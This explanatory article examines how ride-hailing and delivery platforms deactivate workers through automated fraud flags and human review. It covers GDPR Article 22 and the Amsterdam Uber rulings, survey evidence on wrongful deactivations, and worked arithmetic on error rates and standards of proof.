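# What gig-platform deactivation disputes show about overseeing autonomous decision systems

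## What is a deactivation, and how does a platform reach one?

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms, such as Uber and Ola, use apps to match customers with workers who drive passengers or carry orders. A worker receives every job through a personal account in the app. A deactivation occurs when the platform blocks that account, so the worker can no longer get jobs through it. A suspension is a temporary deactivation, often lasting while the platform checks a suspicion. A person at the company, software, or a combination of the two may decide on either, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which.

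Platforms and lawmakers define deactivation differently, which affects any count of deactivations. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver’s Seat* (2026) uses the word only for permanent loss of access and calls deactivations rare. Seattle's law also covers temporary blocks, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources*. Washington State sets a threshold for appeals at three consecutive days, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. Uber also classes a failed background check as a "loss of eligibility" rather than a deactivation, unless local law requires otherwise. Its claim that deactivations are rare therefore excludes suspensions and, in most places, failed background checks, and Uber gives no figure to support it.

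Deactivation is a useful test of how well people oversee automated decisions. Platforms make these decisions in large numbers, and a blocked driver earns nothing from the platform. Drivers who can't log in also find out quickly and have a reason to contest the decision, whereas a job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that software was involved. Since about 2020, courts, regulators, arbitrators and a national tribunal have re-examined the facts of individual cases, so their findings can be compared with the platform's account.

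### One decision, step by step

Uber's published documents are detailed enough to follow a decision from start to finish, though other platforms may work differently. The example here is an imaginary courier whose deliveries keep running late.

A deactivation starts with the data a platform holds. According to its privacy notice for drivers and couriers, Uber (2026) collects the phone's precise location, even when the app is running in the background, and the time, distance, addresses and rating of each trip. It calculates how often the courier accepts and cancels orders, and it holds chat logs, some call recordings, and motion-sensor readings that indicate speeding or harsh braking. It also has identity documents, a profile photo and background-check information from the courier's application, and the app asks for a new selfie from time to time. Customers add complaints, and police and insurers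 may add information. Uber normally keeps trip and location data for seven years, so these records should normally be available for checking an accusation until the dispute is over.

Software then applies a rule or calculates a score. A rule can be as simple as checking whether a driving licence has expired. Scores are less transparent. Uber describes tools that monitor activity in real time, compare it with historical data and look for unusual behaviour. The relevant heading for the late courier in Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* is "time-on-trip fraud", a pattern of trips that take much longer than GPS estimates and other couriers' deliveries in the same city would suggest.

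When the pattern is strong enough, the software produces a flag, a signal that the worker may have broken a rule or fallen below a threshold. Location data alone cannot establish fraud, because fraud depends on intent and the software measures time. A courier who waits at slow restaurants can have the same delays as one who stalls on purpose.

The platform may suspend the worker at this point, before anyone at the company has reviewed the case. Uber states that if it detects potentially fraudulent or unsafe activity, it may limit access or ask the worker to do something first, such as verify their identity. Uber's slide deck *Driver access to the platform* (2023) says more plainly that in fraud cases the company may suspend drivers and then inform them of the violation.

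Next comes human review, if there is any, in which a person employed by the platform examines a flag or a decision. Uber writes that manual reviews "will always play a role", which is weaker than promising that a person will read each file. How much Uber's reviewers did with the fraud software's flags later became a central question in the Dutch courts.

The courier then receives a notice. Uber says its in-app message gives the reason for the deactivation, shows any earlier contact with support, and includes a button for requesting a review. The company promises to give specific reasons except where doing so would put other users at risk. That exception is sensible when a passenger has reported an assault, but it is harder to apply to late deliveries.

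Pressing the button starts an internal appeal, which asks the platform to reconsider. The courier can upload video, photos or documents, and Uber says that a real person evaluates every appeal. Deadlines vary by place. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), a driver has 30 days to appeal and the company normally answers within 14. Another version of Uber's policy sets a standard of proof. To uphold a deactivation, Uber must find it more likely than not that the worker committed a violation serious enough to warrant one. On its page for Italy, Uber offers review only of decisions that remove access for more than seven days and that the driver cannot resolve alone, and it excludes the most serious cases.

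If the appeal fails, the platform treats the removal as final. Uber compares new identity documents and selfies with those it already holds, partly to keep deactivated users from signing up again. For the most serious safety incidents, such as sexual assault, it also shares account information with other participating companies through the firm HireRight. The courier's only remaining option is outside review, meaning reconsideration by a body the platform does not control, such as a court, arbitrator, tribunal or regulator.

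### Review before and after the block

A person can review a flag before or after the block takes effect, and the order determines who is harmed by a mistake. If the review comes first, an innocent courier keeps earning while somebody reads the file, but so does a real fraudster or a driver who really was drunk. If the block comes first, an innocent courier loses income for every day the review takes. Which order does less damage depends on how often the flags are right, how bad the harm would be and how slowly the reviewers work.

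The order also affects which mistakes anyone finds. A platform that reviews flags before acting can routinely check all of them. If it reviews them only on appeal, an error that no worker contests stays in place.

According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance* notice, Seattle law entitles workers to 14 days' warning before deactivation, with the reasons, the specific incidents and all the records that the company considered. Companies can skip the warning only for egregious misconduct or where the law requires an immediate block. Under its less strict general policy, Uber aims to warn workers about reports against them, and to let them respond, "whenever possible".

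In practice the two kinds of review overlap. In a Reuters report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber said that suspensions in its European fraud cases were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. By that account, a person reviews the case after the suspension but before permanent removal. The company can fairly call this review before deactivation, though a driver who has already lost a week's income will see it differently.

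### Who decides, ground by ground

The most common reasons for losing access are fairly mundane. Uber's general US page lists expired documents and failed identity checks, and its Colorado policy lists expired documents and background-check problems. The accusations that end up in court probably account for a small share of deactivations.

Expired documents are the simplest case. Software can compare dates without a person, and the worker can usually end the block by uploading a current licence or insurance certificate. Uber does not say in its policies whether anyone looks before the block begins, but this matters little unless the system has misread the date. Background checks call for more judgement. Local law and Uber's own standards determine the criteria, which include pending criminal charges as well as convictions and driving offences. Uber does not make clear whether a person weighs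 the record or software matches it against a list.

Uber is more explicit about identity checks. The worker takes a selfie before going online and, where the law permits, facial recognition software compares it with the profile photo. If the software reports a mismatch, specialised support agents examine the images, and Uber may deactivate the account only if they agree that the photos don't match. Uber applies the same procedure to documents that its software flags as altered or false. Bad lighting or a changed appearance can make a legitimate worker's selfie fail the match, and the agents may or may not allow for this. Uber does not make clear whether the worker can go online during the review.

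Suspected fraud is the broadest and least clear category. It includes faked trips, false cleaning fees, shared accounts, manipulated GPS signals and unusually frequent cancellations. Uber says it relies on "automated and manual systems, including reviews by fraud specialists", but doesn't say which cases a specialist reviews. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in 2026. It concluded that no human took part in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

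In the United States, an Uber driver's rating is the average of the last 500 scores from riders, and a driver whose average falls below the city's minimum can lose access. One star instead of five lowers an average of 500 scores by only 0.008 but an average of 20 scores by 0.2, so a single bad score matters much more to a new driver. Uber warns drivers who approach the minimum, and it excludes scores from overly negative or biased riders and scores for things outside the driver's control. The Dutch authority found that a computer sometimes permanently removed drivers for low ratings without a person confirming the decision, which Uber denies.

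Customer complaints cover dangerous driving, apparent intoxication, harassment, discrimination and stolen food. Uber says that before any deactivation it reviews eligible reports together with the worker's response, and that its systems help remove complaints made only to get a refund. It may also check whether the phone's sensor data supports an allegation of bad driving. An allegation of intoxication can still lead to an immediate hold, because some laws require one while the company investigates. Uber acknowledges that the smell of alcohol left by passengers can be mistaken for a sign of impairment. It offers to pay for a drug test when a driver faces permanent deactivation for drug-impaired driving.

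The share of this work done by people may be changing. In its privacy notice, Uber counts investigating reported misconduct as customer support and states that it may use generative AI tools for customer support, but it does not specify which tasks.

### Why platforms automate

Uber's main argument is that it serves millions of users a day, and no staff could read every trip record to find false ones. Fraud costs platforms, restaurants or customers money. Passengers need some assurance that their driver is the person who passed the background check, and a stolen account can put a stranger at the wheel within minutes. Platforms also have to keep licences and insurance current, and in some places they must suspend a driver as soon as a passenger alleges intoxication.

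These are good reasons to detect problems automatically but weaker reasons to block people automatically. A reviewer would have to read only the flags, not all the trips, and Uber does not state in its notice how many flags there are. The safety argument is strong for a driver who may be drunk but weak for the courier with late deliveries, who endangers nobody by working another day or two.

### What Article 22 restricts

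European drivers have a legal argument that most American drivers lack. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

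The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information, including biometric data that identify someone, so these limits are relevant to face checks.

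These safeguards give the worker a right to have a person intervene, but they do not require the platform to have a person check before it blocks the worker. The worker may therefore have to use this right after their income has stopped.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft package of amendments to EU digital law, would reword Article 22. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had yet to settle its own, so the existing text still applies. Britain has already replaced the article with its own provisions, 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

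Few people doubt that losing an account is significant for a driver who depends on it for a living, so the argument is about the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. Read literally, that would let a platform avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm", but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept this reading. According to barristers at Fountain Court Chambers, the court found that Uber's human reviews were little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as solely automated. TaxiPoint quotes the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, as saying that the court also applied Article 22 to the calculation of "fraud probability scores". That would mean the law applies when the software flags a driver for suspected fraud,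 well before anyone closes the account.

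## How can anyone tell which deactivations were wrong, and how many?

A court can rule that software alone blocked a driver's account without learning whether the driver committed fraud. Working out how often platforms make mistakes requires knowing how many workers they deactivate and how many of those workers did what the platform suspected. Nobody outside the companies has the second number, and the companies may not have it either.

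### Why there is no public error rate

Platforms publish few totals, and those are hard to use. An Uber spokesperson said that fewer than 2% of the company's New York City drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025 (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*). Wishnia, in *NYC App-Based Drivers*, calculated that this would mean about 1,500 people if the percentage applied to all of the city's roughly 80,000 active ride-hailing drivers. Uber's percentage leaves out suspensions. Uber attributed most of these deactivations to fraud and safety incidents, but that only describes what the drivers were accused of.

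Human Rights Watch reports in *The Gig Trap* (2025) that in 2022 it asked seven platform companies for data on their Texas workforce, including the number of workers, and none supplied it. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate what share of workers lose their accounts, let alone what share lose them by mistake.

Public authorities sometimes have better records. The news outlet Capital & Main obtained data from the city of Chicago, and Walk-Morris (2026) reported in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* that fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hailing platforms had returned. A version republished under the same title by POWER Orlando (2026) gives the share as about 3.5% and the period as January 2019 to July 2026. The data does not separate platforms, and it covers everyone who lost access, whether or not they appealed. The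 share could be this low because nearly all of the drivers deserved removal or because most never managed to contest it.

*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a tool for calculating drivers' lost wages, reports that Colorado now requires periodic reporting of deactivations. That should improve the totals, but they still won't show how many deactivations were mistakes. Companies are fighting some other disclosure rules. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon had gone to court against a New York City law requiring more openness about how they remove workers.

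Many mistakes go unrecorded unless a worker objects, and objecting takes effort. Sandra C., who delivered for Shipt in Austin, told Human Rights Watch that the company emailed her in November 2020 to say that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60 that month. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before she got her account back six days later. A count of successful appeals would miss the original mistake, because she never appealed it.

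Even a case that ends in the worker's favour may not establish whether the deactivation was wrong. A platform that restores an account or pays a settlement usually doesn't have to state whether the accusation was true, and it may do either only because fighting the case would cost more. Some accusations can't be proved or disproved. If a passenger reports a sexual remark, the driver denies it and nobody recorded the trip, an investigator may be unable to determine what happened.

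### False, unfair or automated

People who call a deactivation wrong may mean that the accusation was false, that the procedure was unfair, or that a machine made the decision. These are separate claims, and evidence about one often doesn't show whether the others are true.

Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023) describes the case of Mr Chen, a driver in San Jose. He returned a phone that a customer had left in his car, and the customer then accused him of blackmail. He offered dashcam footage and his messages with the customer, but the company rejected his appeal. If his account is right, the deactivation was wrongful in the plainest sense, because it was based on a false accusation. But the accusation came from a customer, so more accurate software might not have helped him.

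James Jordan, a driver in Los Angeles County, told the same researchers that he learned only when he went to small claims court that Uber had removed him over a set of old passenger complaints. Uber could have been right about every complaint and still have treated him unfairly by not letting him answer. A reviewer can also give a driver full notice and a patient hearing, yet decide wrongly by believing a passenger who is lying.

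Automation is the hardest of the three for a worker to judge. Gregory Hardin told Walk-Morris that Uber flagged his account for being logged in on another device and deactivated it two weeks after he bought a new iPhone. This looks like an automated decision, but Hardin couldn't see whether a person had confirmed it. Uber says a person reviews every appeal, but an appeal comes after the block, so that doesn't show whether a person was involved in the original decision.

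Advocacy groups often assume that algorithms make deactivation decisions, as in the title of Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI*. Rideshare Drivers United are more careful in a footnote, which says only that the decision "appears to be made via algorithms". The drivers in these surveys saw a message on a phone, which doesn't show how the decision was made, because a person's decision can be sent automatically and an automated decision can arrive in a friendly email signed with a name.

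### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers and 1% of them commit fraud. Its software catches 95% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of the honest drivers, so it classifies about 98% of all drivers correctly.

Reviewers then look at every flag before the platform acts. They overturn 10% of the wrong flags and uphold all the correct ones. A tenth of the innocent drivers who lose their accounts appeal, and 80% of those win. No fraudsters appeal in this simplified example.

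| Stage | Honest drivers | Fraudsters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working on the platform | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 1,980 | 950 |
| Deactivated after human review | 1,782 | 950 |
| Contesting the deactivation | about 178 | 0 |
| Reinstated | about 143 | 0 |
| Still deactivated | about 1,639 | 950 |

About two-thirds of the flagged drivers are innocent. Honest drivers outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so a 2% error rate among honest drivers produces more flags than a 95% detection rate among fraudsters. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of fraudsters in the whole group. If 5% of drivers committed fraud, the same software would produce 4,750 correct flags and 1,900 wrong ones, and only 29% of flagged drivers would be innocent. An outsider who doesn't know the base rate can't work out the share of wrong flags from a claim that the software is 98% accurate.

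The appeals correct 143 of the 1,782 wrongful deactivations, or 8%. The arithmetic is short:

share corrected = share who contest × share of those who win = 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

The share of mistakes that appeals correct depends first on how many innocent drivers contest, and then on the reversal rate. With an 80% reversal rate, appeals would correct 80% of the mistakes if every innocent driver contested, but 0.8% if one in a hundred did. The reviewers in this example miss nine wrong flags in ten, but because they see every case, they save 198 innocent drivers, more than the 143 who win on appeal.

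You can't infer the error rate from the reversal rate either. In the example, 65% of the deactivated drivers are innocent, but 80% of appeals succeed. If one in ten fraudsters also appealed and lost, the reversal rate would fall to 52%, even though the platform had made the same mistakes.

Rao and colleagues don't distinguish the reversal rate on appeal from the error rate across all deactivations. They cite an earlier study from Washington State, in which platforms overturned 80% of the decisions that drivers appealed, as a sign that deactivations "remain largely arbitrary". That rate is alarming, and it shows that platforms made many decisions they could not or would not defend. But drivers with good evidence are more likely to appeal than drivers who know they broke the rules, so the overall error rate could be much lower. It would be a similar mistake to take Chicago's 3.5% as proof that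 platforms are nearly always right.

### What the driver surveys found

Surveys can reach workers who never appealed. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California between April and July 2022. They sent the online questionnaire to the association's members and networks and advertised it on Facebook. Two community organisations helped reach drivers who spoke Chinese or Arabic. Of the respondents, 66% had lost access temporarily or permanently. Of these, 30% said the company gave them no reason. Among those who did get a reason, 42% said it was a customer complaint and 10% said it was a low rating.

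Rideshare Drivers United acknowledge that people who wanted to tell somebody about a deactivation may have been more likely to take part, so the 66% figure is a poor guide to California drivers in general. The organisers also found that 69% of drivers of colour had lost access, compared with 57% of white drivers. Among drivers who spoke no English the figure was 86%, compared with 61% among fluent speakers. These comparisons could still be informative if self-selection worked the same way in each group, but it may not have, because the organisers recruited some language groups through separate channels.

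About 10% of drivers on each platform said that they had appealed successfully. The percentages appear to be shares of all deactivated drivers, including those who never appealed, so the success rate among appeals would be higher. On Uber, another 9% had appealed and heard nothing, and 9% had received a response but felt that the company hadn't seriously considered their case. If those groups cover all the Uber appeals, a little over a third succeeded. A further 40% of deactivated Uber drivers said that the company hadn't given them enough information on how to appeal, so Uber is at least partly responsible for how few did.

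Uber gave a different account of the causes. Bienasz reported in an article on the survey that the company said background-check problems were the most common reason for losing access and described its review process as "human-led". Uber's account and the survey's could both be accurate, because a driver who failed a background check has less reason to fill in a questionnaire about unfair treatment.

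The Texas survey in Human Rights Watch's report was smaller and included delivery workers as well as drivers. Between December 2022 and March 2023, local workers hired by Rideshare Drivers United handed out flyers at places such as restaurants, supermarkets and airports, and promoted the survey on social media. Of the 1,028 people who opened the survey, 476 answered at least one question. The researchers kept 127 responses after removing ineligible people, suspected fakes and outliers. Forty of the 127 had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those 40 said the platform had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing.

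Human Rights Watch reads this as a sign of a high error rate. The figure is the most useful in any of these surveys because it is based on the platform's conclusion rather than the worker's belief in their own innocence. But it comes from fewer than 20 people reporting on their own cases. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random. Human Rights Watch warns against generalising from it.

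Two more recent surveys included only people who had already lost their accounts. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which organises taxi and app drivers, surveyed 341 deactivated drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed their answers in October 2025. Khafagy reported that 70% of the drivers removed by Uber and 76% of those removed by Lyft received no prior notice. Wishnia adds that 37% of the Uber group and 43% of the Lyft group lost access over alleged customer complaints, and that many of them never learned when the incident allegedly happened. These answers are evidence about whether the procedure was fair. The analysts also stressed the drivers' high ratings, but a driver with a 4.8 average could still have harassed a passenger.

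The Action Center on Race and the Economy, an advocacy group, surveyed 727 drivers across the United States who had been deactivated in the previous five years. According to Futurism, the drivers described formulaic emails, call-centre loops and AI chatbots. The survey can't show what share of all drivers are deactivated, because it included only drivers who had been.

Self-selected samples can show that a kind of failure exists and how it unfolds, for example that a worker can lose her account over a course she has already taken. If the same complaint turns up in California, Texas and New York among people recruited in different ways, it is unlikely to be an isolated case. But these samples can't show how common the failure is. To find out, someone would have to draw deactivations at random from a platform's own list, including the ones nobody contested, and have an independent investigator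 examine each file.

### Two reversal rates in one city

Reinstatement rates in New York vary widely with the choice of cases. In the Taxi Workers Alliance survey, 95% of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. The Independent Drivers Guild, which is partly funded by Uber and helps drivers appeal, told Wishnia that it had returned more than 4,000 drivers to work in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened.

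The Guild's explanation accounts for some of the gap. Its spokesperson said that drivers often lose access "permanently" over late vehicle inspections or missing licence paperwork and return after fixing the problem, whereas false accusations by riders are harder to handle. When a driver renews an inspection and regains access, that counts as a reinstatement, but the platform hadn't necessarily made a mistake. The Alliance's survey probably undercounts reinstatements, since drivers who had won their appeals had less reason to answer questions about being locked out.

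The Guild's total is also hard to reconcile with Uber's. Doubling Wishnia's estimate of 1,500 permanent deactivations in six months gives about 3,000 a year, fewer than the 4,000 the Guild says it reversed. The years differ slightly, and the Guild may be counting blocks that Uber does not class as permanent. Uber could not confirm the Guild's figure and suggested that it might include old cases. The Alliance and the Guild also had a stake in the numbers, because the Alliance supported a city bill to restrict deactivations and the Guild opposed it.

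### The opposite error

A platform can also err by keeping or reinstating a driver who assaults passengers. This risk is central to a legal fight over New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026. Under the law, large ride-hailing companies generally could not dismiss drivers without just cause or a genuine economic reason, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026). They could still dismiss drivers for fraud, account sharing and "egregious misconduct" such as violence or sexual assault. Thousands of drivers deactivated since 2019 could seek reinstatement, Quartz (2026) reported. Uber sued in June, arguing that the law threatened passenger safety and violated the company's constitutional rights.

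The exceptions address part of Uber's objection, but they work best when the company can prove what happened. They are harder to apply when a passenger reports an assault but won't testify. According to Wishnia, Lyft argues that making complainants give evidence would force victims either to relive the event or to risk the driver staying on the platform. Uber limits the details it gives drivers so that they can't identify the rider. Both policies protect real victims but make it harder for an innocent driver to answer the charge.

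A federal judge blocked the law in July, before it took effect. The judge wrote that the companies were likely to show that the law severely impaired their contracts in order to protect "a narrow class of drivers", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (2026). That reasoning about contracts does not settle how many dangerous drivers, if any, the law would have returned to the road. Unions and workers' advocates have asked an appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

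How sure a platform should be before removing a driver depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, and suppose that keeping a guilty driver does *k* times as much harm as removing an innocent one. If removing an innocent driver counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − *p* for removing the driver and *kp* for keeping them. Removal therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*).

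Uber's "more likely than not" standard matches this rule only when the two mistakes are equally bad (*k* = 1). For late deliveries, keeping a guilty courier might do a quarter of the harm of removing an innocent one, in which case the platform should be 80% sure before removing anyone. For sexual assault, someone might set *k* at 9, which would lower the threshold to 10%. In cases right at that threshold, nine of every ten drivers removed would be innocent. People will disagree about the weights, but a single standard of proof for both accusations is hard to defend. Paying drivers during a short suspension would ease the problem, because innocent drivers would lose less income while suspended as a precaution.

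Counting only the innocent drivers who return would also make a careless reviewer look good. In the invented example, a reviewer who cleared every tenth flag without opening the file would still bring back about 198 honest drivers, the same number as before, but would also let 95 fraudsters keep working.

Judging a form of oversight therefore takes several measurements:

- **Errors found:** how many false accusations or breaches of the rules it brings to light.
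- **Errors reversed:** how many of the affected workers get their accounts back. A regulator can fine a company without restoring anyone's access.
- **Delay:** how long workers wait. Lucy M., a delivery worker in the Human Rights Watch report, sent the platform Favor photos and location data to prove that she had completed an order. She was back at work within about a week and still fell behind on her rent.
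- **Share of cases reached:** what proportion of all deactivations somebody examines, including those that no worker contests.
- **Wrongful reinstatements:** how many workers return after doing what the platform accused them of.

Wrongful reinstatements are probably the hardest errors to count. An innocent driver who stays locked out can complain, but a dangerous driver who is reinstated may go unnoticed until another passenger reports a problem.

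## Did human reviewers check the software's accusations?

The most detailed public account of human review inside a platform comes from a lawsuit in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, filed the case in October 2020 for three UK drivers, and a driver from Lisbon joined them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had permanently deactivated all four for alleged fraud, accusing one of irregular trips and another of using software to manipulate its app. The drivers argued that software had made these decisions without meaningful human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

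Uber denied from the start that it closed accounts without human review. It told the BBC that a specialist team reviewed them manually first, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. The union said it had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers claimed that Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud and immediately removed them. London operators must tell the city's transport regulator when they dismiss a driver, so an accusation of fraud could put the driver's licence at risk as well as the Uber account.

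### The process Uber described

Uber's software for detecting fraud is called ERAF and applies dozens of rules, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The people who investigated its flags belonged to a risk team in Kraków, Poland, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports. Zwenne (2022), in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*, quotes the first Dutch judgment on how the two worked together:

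1. The software flags possible fraud, and Uber's system blocks the driver's access until the driver contacts an Uber employee.
2. Depending on how serious or prolonged the suspected activity is, Uber either warns the driver or has a member of the risk team investigate.
3. The investigator follows internal protocols that list signs of different kinds of fraud. Investigators can also consider other facts that they think relevant from their own knowledge and experience.
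4. If the investigator finds a consistent pattern of fraud, Uber can deactivate the account, but only if two members of the team agree. If they disagree, a third investigates.

This is a reasonable procedure on paper, and the second reviewer makes it look especially careful. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how good each reviewer is. Suppose that each one accepts a false flag with probability *a*, that they judge independently, and that the third reviewer's opinion settles any disagreement. (The judgment specifies only that a third person investigates.) The chance that the team upholds a false flag is then:

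*a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × *a* = *a*²(3 − 2*a*)

Extra reviewers help only if each one catches more than half of the false flags. A team of reviewers who each accept 30% of false flags would accept about 22%, but a team of the reviewers in the invented example above, who accepted 90%, would accept about 97%. That team would catch fewer mistakes than a single reviewer, because a reviewer who spots an error usually gets outvoted. Reviewers who read the same protocol and software output are also likely to make the same mistakes, which further reduces the benefit of adding reviewers.

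### Two rulings in 2021

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account and found that the company had made its decisions after "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. Article 22 therefore did not apply.

The court had not checked whether the reviewers did what Uber described. As *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out, Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation. They had little basis for contesting it, since none of them could see what the team in Kraków did with their files. The paper nevertheless calls the case "clear-cut", because a whole team had taken the decisions. It also notes that, under European guidance, a decision still counts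 as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. Nobody had yet shown whether Uber's employees did more than that.

About two weeks earlier, the same court had decided the other way in a separate case involving six other drivers, five British and one Dutch, whom Uber had also removed for alleged fraud. The court delivered that judgment on 24 February, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*, but it became public only in mid-April, so some accounts date it to April. UK Human Rights Blog confuses these six drivers with the four in the other case.

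Uber did not appear, so the six drivers won by default. The court declared the decisions solely automated and annulled them. It ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week or pay €5,000 per day of delay, and awarded the drivers more than €100,000 in compensation. Uber said it learned of the case only the week before the news broke, and called the judgment "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*.

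Uber's description of the judgment is fair. Hills (2021) explains in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* that the court accepted the union's claim because Uber had not contested it. Hills also reports that Uber accused one driver, Abdifatah Abdalla, of sharing his account after its app detected attempts to log in from two devices in places far apart. Abdalla denied it. Account sharing would explain the attempts, but so would a stolen password. A reviewer would need to ask him about it, and the default judgment doesn't show whether anyone did.

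The transport regulator had also revoked the licence of one of the six because of Uber's report, but a London magistrates' court ordered it to reinstate the licence, according to ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*.

Neither Dutch ruling in 2021 is good evidence about the quality of Uber's reviews. Uber won one case because the drivers had not contradicted its description of the reviews. In the other, the court ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers after the company failed to appear and argue its case.

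### The appeal

The four drivers in the contested case appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human intervention had not been meaningful for three of them. The court gave three linked judgments that day, and some online summaries mix them up. The number of the deactivation judgment ends in 793. WageIndicator files its summary under 796, which belongs to a case about access to data, and wrongly states that human intervention was meaningful in every case.

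The appeal court still required the drivers to prove that the decisions were solely automated. But it gave Uber a heavier duty than usual to support its denial, because Uber held most of the relevant information, according to the extracts in Zwenne (2024), in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*. This is sensible, because if drivers had to prove what happened inside the risk team without seeing its records, a platform could defeat almost any claim by describing a good procedure.

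Uber again relied on its software, its protocols and its two reviewers. The court was unconvinced that the reviews of three of the drivers were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court Chambers translates it. BDK Advokati explain that Uber had not shown how the reviewers influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them respond. Their notices lacked specific details of the alleged fraud, and Uber told them the decision was final.

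The fourth driver, whom BDK Advokati call plaintiff 3, lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible. This driver's notice had also described the conduct that led to the deactivation.

The interview made human involvement plausible, because a conversation can bring out facts that the software doesn't have. A driver can explain a long wait, a borrowed phone or a road closure, and the reviewer can then check the explanation against the trip records. But the interview is weak evidence that the driver's answers could have changed the outcome. An employee can hold an interview after privately deciding to remove the driver, and a platform that wanted to satisfy a court with little effort could add a five-minute call to every case.

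### What would have shown that the reviews mattered

The EU's guidelines on Article 22 require human review to be more than a symbolic gesture. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. BDK Advokati add that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. Zwenne quotes an example from the guidelines in which software in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision. That decision is not solely automated.

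Uber's account of its reviewers' authority was good. It said they could rule out fraud as well as confirm it, and that no reviewer could remove a driver alone. But this authority matters little if they never used it. The best evidence that they did would have been cases in which the software flagged a driver and the team cleared them, and a count of those cases. WageIndicator reports that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team contacted a blocked driver and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. This gap is hard to explain if such conversations were routine, since Uber should have had records of them.

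The reviewers' **competence** is harder to judge from outside. Uber described a specialised team that drew on its knowledge and experience. Job descriptions and training records could have supported this, but a test of the team's decisions would have been better evidence. Uber could have asked experienced investigators to re-examine a random sample of closed accounts without seeing the first decision, and counted how often they disagreed with it.

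The reviewers' limited information probably counted most against Uber. Uber's protocols required them to look beyond the software's output, but a reviewer can do that and still see only Uber's own data. In the three successful drivers' cases, nothing showed that the reviewers had heard the driver's side. Location data can't establish intent, so leaving out the driver's explanation removes some of the most important evidence.

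A reviewer also needs enough **time**. The guidelines imply this by requiring reviewers to consider all the relevant data, which nobody can do in 30 seconds, even with full authority. If a team spends *H* working hours a day on *N* flags, and two people must examine each flag, each reviewer has an average of *H*/(2*N*) hours per flag. With 100 hours and 1,000 flags, that is three minutes. These numbers are invented, but Uber could calculate the real average from its staffing and case records. That average would be better evidence of the quality of the reviews than the rule that two people must agree.

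### When a person mostly follows the score

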